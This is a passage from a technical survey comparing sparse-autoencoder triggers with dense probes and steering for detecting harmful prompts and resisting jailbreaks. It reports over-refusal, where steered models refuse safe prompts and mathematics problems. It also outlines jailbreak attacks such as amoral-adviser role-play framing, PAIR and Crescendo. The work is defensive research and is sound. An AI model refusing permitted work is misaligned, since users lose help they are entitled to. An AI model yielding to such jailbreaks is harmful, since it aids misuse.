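These refusal rates allow a rough estimate of how often the condition fires. If it fires on a share g of prompts, regardless of how the model would have answered them, the CAST rate is g times the always-steered rate plus (1 − g) times the unsteered rate. For Hermes 2 Pro, this gives g = 81% on harmful prompts and 1.5% on harmless ones. Across six of the models, g ranges from 76% to 83% on harmful prompts and from 0.6% to 7% on harmless ones. The formula fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused so many harmful prompts without steering that steering could add few refusals.

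The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so the low false-trigger rates may not hold elsewhere. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which introduces a later steering method, reports that models under CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems because they refused to answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rule was to steer when the score fell below a threshold, and most mathematics problems fell below it. Such a rule fires on any prompt that lacks a certain component, harmful or not. Lee and colleagues' search chose this kind of rule for three of their seven models. An SAE feature can't fail in quite this way, because it fires only when something is present.

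The condition can also be a weak detector to begin with. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that when the CAST search was run on three other models to reduce toxic text, the best settings reached F1 scores of only 70% to 73%. A rule that always fires would score 67% if half the examples were positive. CAST often failed to turn steering on at all in these tests, especially in Gemma 2 2B.

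### The same test with different directions

A feature in a JumpReLU SAE fires when its score exceeds its threshold:

w·h + b > θ

Here w is the feature's row of the encoder matrix and b is its constant. A difference-in-means detector, one of the simplest dense conditions, takes the average h on hazardous text minus the average h on harmless text, calls the result c, and fires when

c·h > τ

If c = w and τ = θ − b, the two rules are identical. Each divides activation space with one flat boundary and requires one dot product per token, so a feature trigger is no faster than a dense direction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) write SAE detectors in this form in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. They exclude TopK SAEs, in which a feature fires only if its activation is among the k largest. CAST uses a similar test, but takes the absolute value of the dot product and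 divides it by the length of h.

The rules differ in where the direction comes from. SAE training chooses each w to help rebuild h on general text, without labels, and a designer then picks from a fixed set of perhaps 16,000 directions. A method with labelled examples can choose any direction, including any in that set, so given enough representative examples it should do at least as well as the best single feature. Features can do better only if restricting the choice helps. It may help when examples are few or unrepresentative, because a freely chosen direction may pick up quirks of the sample, while a feature that tracks a real concept may be safer.

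A rule that joins several features with "or" can separate tokens that a single direction can't. Suppose feature 1 detects explosives, feature 2 detects nerve agents, and each fires when its score exceeds 2. Tokens with scores (3, 0) and (0, 3) set off the rule, but a token with scores (1.5, 1.5), from a news report that touches lightly on both topics, does not. No threshold on a single direction can reproduce this result, because the third token lies halfway between the other two. Any linear score gives it the average of their scores, so if both of those exceed the threshold, the average does too.

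If the token at (1.5, 1.5) is dangerous, a single dense direction does better than the "or" rule. A direction that adds the two scores and fires above 2.5 catches all three tokens, while the "or" rule misses the one with two weak signals. So "or" rules suit a hazard made of separate, clearly marked topics, and a dense direction suits one that shows up as many weak signals at once.

### Detecting named concepts

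Wu and colleagues' test seems to favor SAE features. Its 500 concepts come from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept has a feature that supposedly detects it. Each concept has 144 training passages, half with the concept and half without, and about 72 test passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages that contain the concept, and the Gemma models under test wrote the ordinary passages without it. Some test passages use a related word in an unrelated sense. The table gives the average AUROC over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. AUROC is the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

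| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE feature picked with the training passages | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 |
| SAE feature picked by its label | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.652 |

SAE features do worse than difference in means mainly because they are chosen by their labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training passages to find the best feature for each concept, the gap shrank from 0.247 to 0.025. But a designer who has those passages can compute the difference in means just as easily. Adding passages without the concept until only about 1% contained it hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

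Word counts did nearly as well as the best SAE feature, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a detector responds to vocabulary, which is easier than telling a dangerous question from a harmless one on the same subject. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a passage's score is the maximum or the mean of its token scores, and the choice affects features that fire on a single word in a long passage.

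The low score for the first principal component is relevant to CAST, which computes its condition vector the same way. The direction of greatest variation does not necessarily separate the two groups. Wu and colleagues fitted the component to positive passages only, but found no significant difference when they used all passages, as CAST does. Their score doesn't apply directly to CAST, because Lee and colleagues average over each prompt first and then search for a good layer. Still, CAST might detect harm better with a difference in means, and the comparison would take little compute. Jørgensen and Hansen's later rebuttal of AxBench concerns steering and does not change the detection scores.

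### Probing 113 datasets

One concept benchmark might be a bad match for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used Gemma 2 9B's activations at layer 20, on the last token of each prompt. For each SAE probe, they fitted a weighted sum of the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to h, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

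Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would favour SAEs, so they chose the method for each task by its validation score. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added, then compared the test scores of the two choices. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

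The researchers tested harder conditions that were expected to favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the labels. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. Under scarcity and imbalance, the procedure sometimes chose SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks because of their validation scores, but the advantage did not carry over to the test data. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team describes a pattern of gains vanishing each time they found a strong baseline.

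Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight tasks on shifted data, such as the same sentences in another language, and logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe. They then had a language model rank a probe's eight features by the relevance of their labels. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room", the top feature responded to mentions of living rooms and the bottom one to scientific equipment. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. For a third task, on politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. Labels can therefore help identify bad features to remove from a trigger list, but the gains were modest.

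These probes are more flexible than an "or" rule over trigger features, because a fitted probe can give a doubtful feature a small weight. The study didn't test "or" rules. One might do better on a hazard with several separate parts, but the study's results give little reason to expect this in general.

### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors for harmful intent in user prompts, the condition that safety triggers most need to detect. They expected a few SAE features to capture the essential concepts and so generalise better than a dense probe. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Some harmful prompts included one of four jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such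 as a word count.

The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a dense linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. Probes on about 20 SAE features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

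Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of h. It scored about 0.001 lower than a probe on h itself on the training prompts and 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones. The SAE's error term apparently contains part of the signal that generalises, so choosing better trigger features is unlikely to recover it.

The researchers offer several explanations without settling on one. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no short list of features for it. The SAEs may also lack some of the right features, or have equally good features for accidental patterns in the training data. The result was one reason the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

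Smith and colleagues at DeepMind describe an Anthropic study in which SAE features did have a slight advantage when the probe took each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. The study covered biology-related misuse, which is closer to the unlearning work than general harmful intent is. Smith's team saw only a small gain from taking the maximum, perhaps because Gemma concentrates the relevant information on the token that ends the user's turn. They add that, in the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, probes with an attention step gave similar benefits without an SAE.

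### Tests from 2026

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. The share in a real language model is unknown, but a designer can't assume that an SAE has a feature for a given hazard.

Dense probes also make errors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests in four model families flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful in an independent test set. A threshold set on one dataset also did not work on another. These results are less favorable than DeepMind's 0.999, but DeepMind's team had included harmless prompts with harmful wording in the training data. The contrast suggests that training on such prompts matters a great deal, for dense directions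 as much as for features.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why linear probes can fail on new data. Let z be the list of concepts in a text, and suppose the model's activation is h = Wz for some matrix W. If h has at least as many entries as there are concepts, and no two concept lists give the same h, then any label that is linear in z is also linear in h, and a linear probe can find it. Under superposition, h has fewer entries than there are concepts, so this guarantee no longer holds. A linear probe may still fit the combinations of concepts in its training data but fail on new ones. The researchers report that SAEs also fail on such data. A jailbreak is often a new combination, with a familiar hazard inside an unfamiliar story.

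Sparse detectors can outperform dense ones when training examples are scarce. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) compares two probes that detect whether a prompt requires a tool, such as a web search. With 900 training prompts, a sparse probe on 151 neurons reached an AUROC of 0.934, while a dense probe on 94,720 inputs reached 0.880. The dense probe scored 0.9998 on its training data, so it had largely memorised the prompts. But the sparse probe used the model's own neurons and needed no SAE.

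No 2026 study seems to have compared a short list of trigger features from a newer SAE with a dense condition on the same hazardous prompts and near misses. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts and sets its threshold so that at most 5% of benign validation prompts raise an alarm. This is a sound design for testing a trigger, but the detector is a weighted sum of features rather than a rule that checks whether features on a short list fire. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes probes on a single feature, but for sentiment, emotion and news topics.

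### Readable triggers and named dense detectors

SAE features still have an advantage over dense directions when nobody knows what to look for. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. Removing this and other formatting differences also helped the dense probe, and the team doubted that they would have noticed the problem without an SAE. CAST's harmless examples also come from Alpaca, and Lee and colleagues applied only basic quality checks to the data, so their condition vectors may contain similar shortcuts.

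Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find such problems without an SAE by looking at the texts on which a dense probe scored highest. Reading those texts takes more effort than reading a label, but they often show more accurately what a detector responds to. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues think SAEs are especially strong for discovering unknown concepts but may be less effective for acting on known ones. A trigger for bioweapons questions falls in the second group because it acts on a known concept.

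Features also need no labelled examples, at least when a designer picks them by their labels, but labelled examples were inexpensive in AxBench. GPT-4o-mini wrote each passage for less than $0.00006, so the 72 training passages that contain a given concept cost under half a cent. Labelled passages raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.942. Realistic near misses are harder to write, but a feature trigger also needs them to set and check its threshold.

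Reuse is a stronger argument for SAE features, because once an SAE exists, covering a new hazard only requires adding features to the list of triggers. However, each SAE is specific to one model and one layer, and the DeepMind results suggest that a chat model needs an SAE trained partly on chat data. Dense probes can sometimes be reused across models. In the 2026 study of linear probes, probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two models derived from it, even though further training had rotated the harm direction by up to 35 degrees.

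Named conditions and logical rules don't require an SAE either. Lee and colleagues joined CAST conditions with "or", for example to refuse a prompt that contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. They could also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversing worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

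*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, January 2026) defines 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation. For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote a few hundred short texts, and the target model revised them while thinking about the element. A small neural network then learned to recognise the elements from the target model's activations. Anyone can write rules that combine these elements. The rule for tax scams fires when a conversation contains both a threat and taxation. The rule for racist content requires content creation, an ethnic or racial identity, and either a threat or hate speech, so a question about a group's history shouldn't trigger it. When a rule fires, a reader can see which elements caused it and on which tokens.

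The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse, each with 500 benign conversations on closely related subjects. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of misuse detected and the share of benign conversations not flagged.

| | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GAVEL* | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% |
| One classifier per kind of misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
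| CAST | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |

The middle row is the most useful comparison because that classifier also uses activations but learns each kind of misuse as a whole. On phishing, it flagged 35% of the benign conversations, while *GAVEL* flagged almost none. *GAVEL* requires several elements at once, which probably explains much of the difference, and a designer could write the same kind of "and" rule over SAE features.

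CAST did badly partly because of its thresholds. On online-shopping scams, its score ranked conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but the condition fired on 96% of the benign ones. On tax scams, its AUROC was 0.08, meaning it usually scored benign conversations above scams. The conversations had 7 to 18 exchanges, while Lee and colleagues designed CAST to check a single prompt. The AUROC scores from AxBench and DeepMind would not reveal threshold errors like the one on shopping scams, because AUROC measures ranking without setting the threshold that a working trigger needs.

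*GAVEL* doesn't show that single dense directions work as detectors, since its detector is a recurrent network that takes input from several layers. GPT-4.1 generated both its training texts and its test conversations, which may make the elements easier to recognise than in real use. On 1,000 benign conversations from two public collections, *GAVEL* with Mistral-7B gave false alarms on 0.8% of those from one collection and 8.8% of those from the other. At the higher rate, nearly all its alarms would be false wherever misuse is rare.

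## Feature edits and dense steering compared on two tasks

Detection scores measure how well a system decides when to edit, but not how the edit affects the model. A mediocre trigger may be good enough if false triggers do little harm, and even an excellent trigger is useless if the edit breaks the model. Two projects compared the end results of SAE-based and dense systems, one on keeping a model from using a certain coding technique and the other on making models resist jailbreaks.

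### Keeping regular expressions out of generated tests

In December 2024, Adam Karvonen and three co-authors published the case study *Sieve* on the Tilde Research blog. The task came from Benchify, a company that used a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to look for errors. Benchify wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions (regexes), which are patterns for matching text. The model was much more likely to write a test without false alarms when it used ordinary string functions, even if the test then covered fewer cases.

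With Benchify's system prompt, the model apparently followed the other rules but not the one against regexes. When the company changed the prompt to stop the regexes, the model began to ignore other instructions. Benchify also tried having a second model rewrite the answers, and gave that up too.

The Sieve team trained its own SAEs on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layers 8, 10 and 12. Training used a billion tokens of Python code and coding questions and took about nine hours on one A100 GPU. Tilde Research advises against using these SAEs for general purposes because the training data were narrow. An SAE trained only on code has more room for features about coding habits than a general one of the same size, so Sieve's success is weak evidence that a trigger can be found in a general SAE.

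The team used the same features to detect regexes and to steer the model away from them. According to one participant in an online discussion of the project, the code computes the activations of the chosen features and shifts h along their decoder directions by a corresponding amount. But these are TopK SAEs, so code that computes only a few features can't determine whether each would have ranked in the top K. A feature could then trigger an edit on tokens where it would have been inactive during training.

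The timing of such an edit matters a great deal for a rule like this one. An always-on edit also disturbs code that never needed a regex. A per-token edit leaves that code alone but may come too late. As the team pointed out, by the time a model writes a line with a regex, it has often skipped the imports or variables that another solution would need, so steering it away at that point could produce a test that doesn't run. A per-input edit avoids this by deciding once, from the prompt, and then steering the whole reply, but it has to predict that a regex is likely, which is harder than recognising one. Dense vectors can be used with any of these timings, so a comparison between an SAE edit and a dense edit is informative only if both use the same one.

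### Why the SAE system won

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, started the discussion by calling *Sieve*, if its result held up, the first known use of SAEs on a problem found in practice. The team had compared its features with directions from supervised probes, trained on its own datasets, for both detecting regexes and steering. Marks thought the features probably did better because good data that isolate regex use are hard to collect and because steering with the features had fewer side effects.

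Marks doubted that the first reason, which concerns the detector, would continue to hold. He thought collecting the data was "tricky and annoying" rather than impossible, and weakly guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train a probe that beats the SAE. He put the chance that the team had been unlucky with its probe data at about 30%. The detection results discussed earlier support his doubt, since dense probes did at least as well as features once labelled examples were available.

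The second reason concerns the edit, and it surprised him more. He had expected a prompt to control the model more precisely than SAE steering, which often has unintended effects. Another participant attributed the SAE edit's precision to the gate, which applies the edit only on some inputs, whereas a prompt is present on every input. If that is right, a dense edit with an equally good gate might have had just as few unintended effects.

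A dense edit can also adapt to the input. Orthogonalisation removes whatever component of h lies along a direction d of length one:

h' = h − (d·h) d

Orthogonalisation has no threshold, though the same participant considered it even more conditional than a clamp because the size of the edit depends on h. In the earlier toy example, feature 2 has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and is inactive on the token (1, 1), so ablating it changes nothing. Orthogonalising against the same direction subtracts 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.16, −0.12), which removes most of the vector. If this edit ran only when d·h exceeded 3, the token would not change.

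Several participants thought that Benchify might need neither method. A program can find a regex in finished code by searching the text, so the company could use rejection sampling, discarding any test that contains a regex and having the model write another. If each attempt breaks a rule with probability p, the model needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. Steering that cuts p from 10% to 1% lowers this average from 1.11 to 1.01, which hardly justifies the effort. With 20 independent rules of this kind, the average falls from 8.2 to 1.2, and steering starts to look worthwhile.

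The Sieve team replied that rejection sampling was a strong baseline it had not considered and suspected would do well. It agreed that Benchify would have to discard whole blocks of code, for the same reason that a per-token edit can come too late. Another suggestion was to check the output every 100 tokens or so, go back when a regex appears, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and continue. Dhruv Pai, a co-author, called this a reasonable baseline but thought that resampling would take a lot of compute and that the comment would be hard to place usefully. Someone else answered that a system that stores its earlier computations should be able to go back with little extra compute. Nobody in the discussion reported testing either method.

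*Sieve* was not in production at the time of the discussion. It ran on a library that one participant considered too slow for commercial use, and Benchify was prioritizing work unrelated to machine learning. The team said it was looking for tasks where a text search can't determine success or failure, since steering is most likely to be practical there. Tasks involving harmful requests fit that description much better than tasks involving regexes.

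### Shifting features to undo a jailbreak

The other comparison is about jailbreaks. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, introduced Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta). The method starts from pairs of prompts, where one is a plain harmful request and the other contains the same request word for word inside a jailbreak, such as a story that casts the model as an amoral adviser. The activations on the words of the request differ between the two prompts because, in the second, the model has already processed the jailbreak text.

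For each feature j and each pair, CC-Delta computes

d_j = (mean of f_j over the request's tokens, plain) − (mean of f_j over the same tokens, inside the jailbreak)

and Δ_j is the average of d_j over all pairs. A positive Δ_j means that the jailbreak weakens the feature. The method drops features whose d_j is nonzero in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect formatting. It then uses a statistical test to keep features that shift consistently in one direction, and ranks them by the absolute median of d_j divided by its standard deviation. The top n features, usually tens to hundreds, form the set S.

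A feature that changes in fewer than half of the pairs has a median change of exactly zero and ranks last. The training pairs came from five jailbreak templates in equal numbers, so a feature that responds to only one or two of them can't rank highly. This probably helps the method with jailbreaks that were not in the training pairs.

The edit adds a multiple of Δ_j to each selected feature, decodes the result and restores the SAE's error. Most of this cancels, leaving

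h' = h + α Σ_{j in S} Δ_j v_j

Unlike a clamp, this edit does not depend on f_j(h), so it is one fixed vector that can be computed in advance. CC-Delta adds it to every token of every prompt and reply except special formatting tokens. The edit is therefore not conditional at run time, and "context-conditioned" describes only how the method chooses features. Assogba and colleagues confirmed that the precomputed vector gives the same result to within about two parts in ten million on average, while running the full SAE took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the vector.

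Two of the baselines also steer with dense edits. The team's version of Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages h over all tokens of each prompt, subtracts the jailbreak average from the plain one, and adds the resulting vector at the same layer as CC-Delta. Linear Activation Transport (LinearAcT) fits a scale and a shift for each entry of the activations and applies them throughout the network. CC-Delta and CAA therefore both add a fixed vector at run time, and CC-Delta uses the SAE only to build its vector.

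### How CC-Delta performed

The team collected 808 harmful requests, trained on half of them and tested on the rest with twelve jailbreaks, seven of which were absent from training. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score that two automated graders gave the replies. The graders score only whether a reply helps with the harmful request, so nonsense counts as safe. Utility is the average of the scores for MMLU, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required length or format) and fluency.

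The table gives the safety score and then the IFEval score for the instruction-tuned version of each model. The steering results use the safest setting that lowered no utility score by more than 10 points. The last column gives results when a short instruction to behave responsibly precedes the user's text.

| Model | Unsteered | CC-Delta | CAA | LinearAcT | Reminder in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
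| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 65.7 | 63.3 / 56.4 | 60.4 / 55.9 | 56.2 / 60.6 | 60.1 / 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 81.1 | 70.5 / 71.9 | 70.1 / 73.1 | 60.9 / 76.7 | 63.8 / 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.5 | 74.1 / 77.7 | 67.4 / 84.4 | not reported | 77.3 / 84.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 80.2 | 70.4 / 72.8 | 57.3 / 71.5 | 68.8 / 74.0 | 64.1 / 82.0 |

CC-Delta was the safest of the three steering methods on every model, but its lead varied a lot. On Gemma 2 9B, it was only 0.4 points safer than CAA and followed instructions slightly worse, and CAA did better on the jailbreaks seen in training. On Qwen, LinearAcT came within two points of CC-Delta on safety and kept a little more utility. On Llama, the reminder beat CC-Delta on both measures.

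The lead over CAA was clearer against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model uses the target model's replies to rewrite the request over up to twenty turns. The table gives safety under two limits on how far any one utility score may fall.

| Model | Unsteered | CC-Delta, 10 points | CAA, 10 points | CC-Delta, 50 points | CAA, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
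| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 21.8 | 77.2 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 88.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 89.4 | 62.3 |

With the looser limit, CC-Delta was far safer than CAA on three models at similar overall utility. CC-Delta also has more combinations of settings to pick the best from, because it tunes both the number of features and the strength, while CAA tunes only the strength. In the team's graphs for Llama, CAA jumps abruptly from little effect to heavy damage.

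The main drawback is weaker instruction-following. Under the 10-point limit, IFEval fell by 7 to 9 points on the four models, while MMLU fell by less than 3. Across settings, IFEval fell roughly linearly as safety rose. This may be because many jailbreaks are themselves elaborate instructions, such as to play a character or answer in two voices, so a vector that makes the model less likely to follow them may also make it less likely to follow legitimate instructions. With no limit on damage, CC-Delta reached a safety of about 99 on every model, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20.

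### Why the same selection did not help the dense vector

On Llama, the researchers removed two parts of the selection step, separately and together. Comparing whole prompts instead of the matched request tokens worsened the trade-off between safety and utility, with large drops in MMLU. Keeping the matched tokens but ranking features by the size of their average shift, without the statistical test, also made the trade-off much worse. Removing both parts produced high safety and very low utility. When the researchers gave CAA the matched tokens, safety no longer rose with steering strength. They suspect that a dense vector loses necessary information when it ignores the tokens of the jailbreak itself.

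The algebra suggests another explanation. Because h is the sum of the feature contributions, a constant and the error, the matched-token version of CAA's vector equals

Σ_j Δ_j v_j + (average change in the error)

where the sum runs over all features. CC-Delta keeps a few terms of this sum and drops the rest, along with the error. Suppose the jailbreak lowers a safety-relevant feature by a steady 2 and a formatting feature by 6 on average, with wide variation between prompts. If their directions are perpendicular, the dense vector is (2, 6), and restoring 2 units of the first means adding 6 of the second. CC-Delta can discard the noisy feature and add (2, 0). Ranking by size alone would pick the formatting feature first, which fits the poor result without the statistical test.

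So the SAE contributes a set of parts to choose from here, and Jørgensen and Hansen also found that better selection makes SAE steering more competitive. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier studies, including that of Wu and colleagues, found SAE steering weak because they used only a handful of features and may have trusted the labels too much. But Assogba and colleagues did not test a dense vector built with comparable filtering, such as one that keeps only the entries of h that shift consistently, so the evidence for selection is still stronger than the evidence for SAEs themselves.

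The selected features are hard to interpret. Of the top 25 on Llama, the highest-ranked one has a label about freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but others have labels about music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. Ten of the first twelve have average activations between 10.7 and 11.0 on the plain requests. Such similar values are odd for features with unrelated meanings and suggest that the features respond to something the labels don't describe.

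They would also make poor triggers, because the jailbreak weakened all 25 and only six fired on any training example inside a jailbreak. A self-gated clamp on the other 19 would never have acted on those examples. A rule that fires when the features are inactive wouldn't work either, because SAE features are also inactive on most harmless text. A gated version of CC-Delta would have to detect harm with different features, such as the harm features that barely weakened on Llama in Yeo and colleagues' experiments.

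### Separating the trigger from the edit

Neither CC-Delta nor CAA has a trigger, so the difference in their results comes entirely from the edit. *Sieve* combined detection and steering, so its better results could come from a better detector, a better direction, or a gate that left most tokens unedited.

CC-Delta's results also suggest how much a trigger could add. The team tested OpenAI's Moderation API, an external classifier, as a filter for harmful prompts. It raised safety to between 78.9 and 84.3 on the twelve main jailbreaks, well above CC-Delta's scores under the 10-point limit, and it also beat CC-Delta under that limit against PAIR. CC-Delta could raise safety further only by doing more damage to the model's utility. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because the team assigned it the utility of the unmodified model and did not count harmless prompts it might block.

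A gate in front of CC-Delta would recover much of the lost instruction-following. If the gate fired on 90% of jailbreaks and 5% of harmless prompts, as in the earlier Qwen3-4B example, safety on Gemma 2 9B would be about 69 instead of 70.5, and IFEval would be about 80.6 instead of 71.9. The designer could then use a stronger edit.

Researchers could measure the contributions of the vector and the gate separately by testing them in different combinations. They could put the CC-Delta vector and the CAA vector behind the same gate, scaled so that both move h by the same distance, and also run each without a gate. They could then hold the vector fixed and compare gates based on a short list of trigger features, a dense condition, and the true labels of the prompts. The true labels give a perfect gate, so they would show how much better detection could improve results at most. For *Sieve*, the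 equivalent test would use the SAE features to determine when to apply the dense edit, and the dense probe to determine when to apply the feature edit.

CC-Delta might lose much of its lead over CAA if a perfect gate kept both vectors off harmless prompts. CAA also reached a safety of 97 to 99 on the main jailbreaks when there was no limit on damage, so its weakness is mostly the harm it does to other abilities. The choice of vector would then matter mainly for whether the model refuses in readable sentences, since both methods left fluency at 20 or lower at full strength.

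## Measuring damage to unrelated capabilities

A trigger is useful only if leaving the edit on all the time would harm ordinary use, and the refusal clamp of O'Brien and colleagues does a lot of harm. To find their feature, they had Phi-3 Mini refuse one request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 on 250 WildGuard prompts and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

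The table gives percentages. Crescendo is an automated attack that runs over several turns of conversation. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the gated column, the clamp applies only when a separate classifier labels the prompt unsafe.

| | Unsteered | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 | Clamp to 12, gated | Safety reminder in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 85.9 | 69.5 |
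| Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | not reported | 29.4 |
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 9.1 | 18.1 |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 22.0 | 55.2 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 65.7 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 84.7 | 83.5 |

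Without a gate, the stronger clamp cut the model's score on school mathematics, a subject with no connection to refusal, by more than half. The reminder in the prompt did slightly better against Crescendo and left the three accuracy scores almost unchanged, but it made the model refuse over half of XSTest's safe prompts.

Steering with a refusal feature is expected to make a model refuse more safe prompts. The lost accuracy is more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The steered model gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than the other three. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU. In high-school world history it fell from 81.4% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In college mathematics it fell only from 35% to 30%, mainly because it was already low before steering.

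To check whether the loss of accuracy was specific to the refusal feature, the team amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. In some cases accuracy fell further than with the refusal feature. The steered model also brought philosophy into unrelated answers and claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing one feature to a high value on every token, whatever the feature represents.

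Stronger clamps do much more damage. With two refusal features clamped to 4, MMLU accuracy was 65.8% and GSM8K accuracy was 84.5%. With both clamped to 12, the scores were 26.0% and 8.3%. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off at much lower clamp values. A clamp of 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%. For this setting, the main results table also lists 60.65% refusals of safe XSTest prompts, but the appendix gives 8.0%. The larger figure is probably a copying error, because the GSM8K score in the same row is also 60.65%.

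*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites these losses as a reason to measure side effects, and tries to forecast them before anyone steers the model. It predicts how stable a feature's effect is across contexts and how far the edit spreads to other features. These forecasts could help rule out bad targets early, but spread to other features is not the same as lost accuracy.

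### Splitting the average loss

For a gated edit, the average loss on harmless prompts has two parts:

average loss = r + q × d

Here r is any damage that occurs on every prompt, whether or not the rule fires. The false-trigger rate q is the share of harmless prompts on which the rule fires, and d is the average extra loss on those prompts.

As an invented example, suppose a rule fires on 5% of harmless prompts, accuracy on those prompts falls by 30 points, and r is zero. The average loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, which would look minor in a results table even though the whole loss falls on 5% of the prompts. The same people may also be affected repeatedly. If biology makes up 10% of all prompts, and the rule fires on half of those and on nothing else, the overall rate is still 5%. A student who asks only biology questions then loses 15 points on average, while a benchmark without biology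 questions shows no loss.

The gated experiment of O'Brien and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula. Their system skips the SAE for prompts that the classifier labels safe, so r is zero. The always-on clamp lowers the MMLU score by 32.8 points, and the gated clamp lowers it by 2.6. If clamping lowers accuracy on the triggered questions as much as on the average question, the classifier fired on about 8% of MMLU questions. The same calculation on refusals of safe WildGuard prompts gives about 5%. The two rates differ because they depend on the prompts as well as the classifier.

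The calculation does not work on GSM8K, because the gated model scored 2.2 points higher than the unsteered one. The gate only decides when to apply a harmful clamp, so it should not improve mathematics, and the gain is probably variation between runs. Always-on clamping lowered the score by 47 points, so a 4% false-trigger rate would lower it by about 1.9 points, which a 2.2-point variation could hide.

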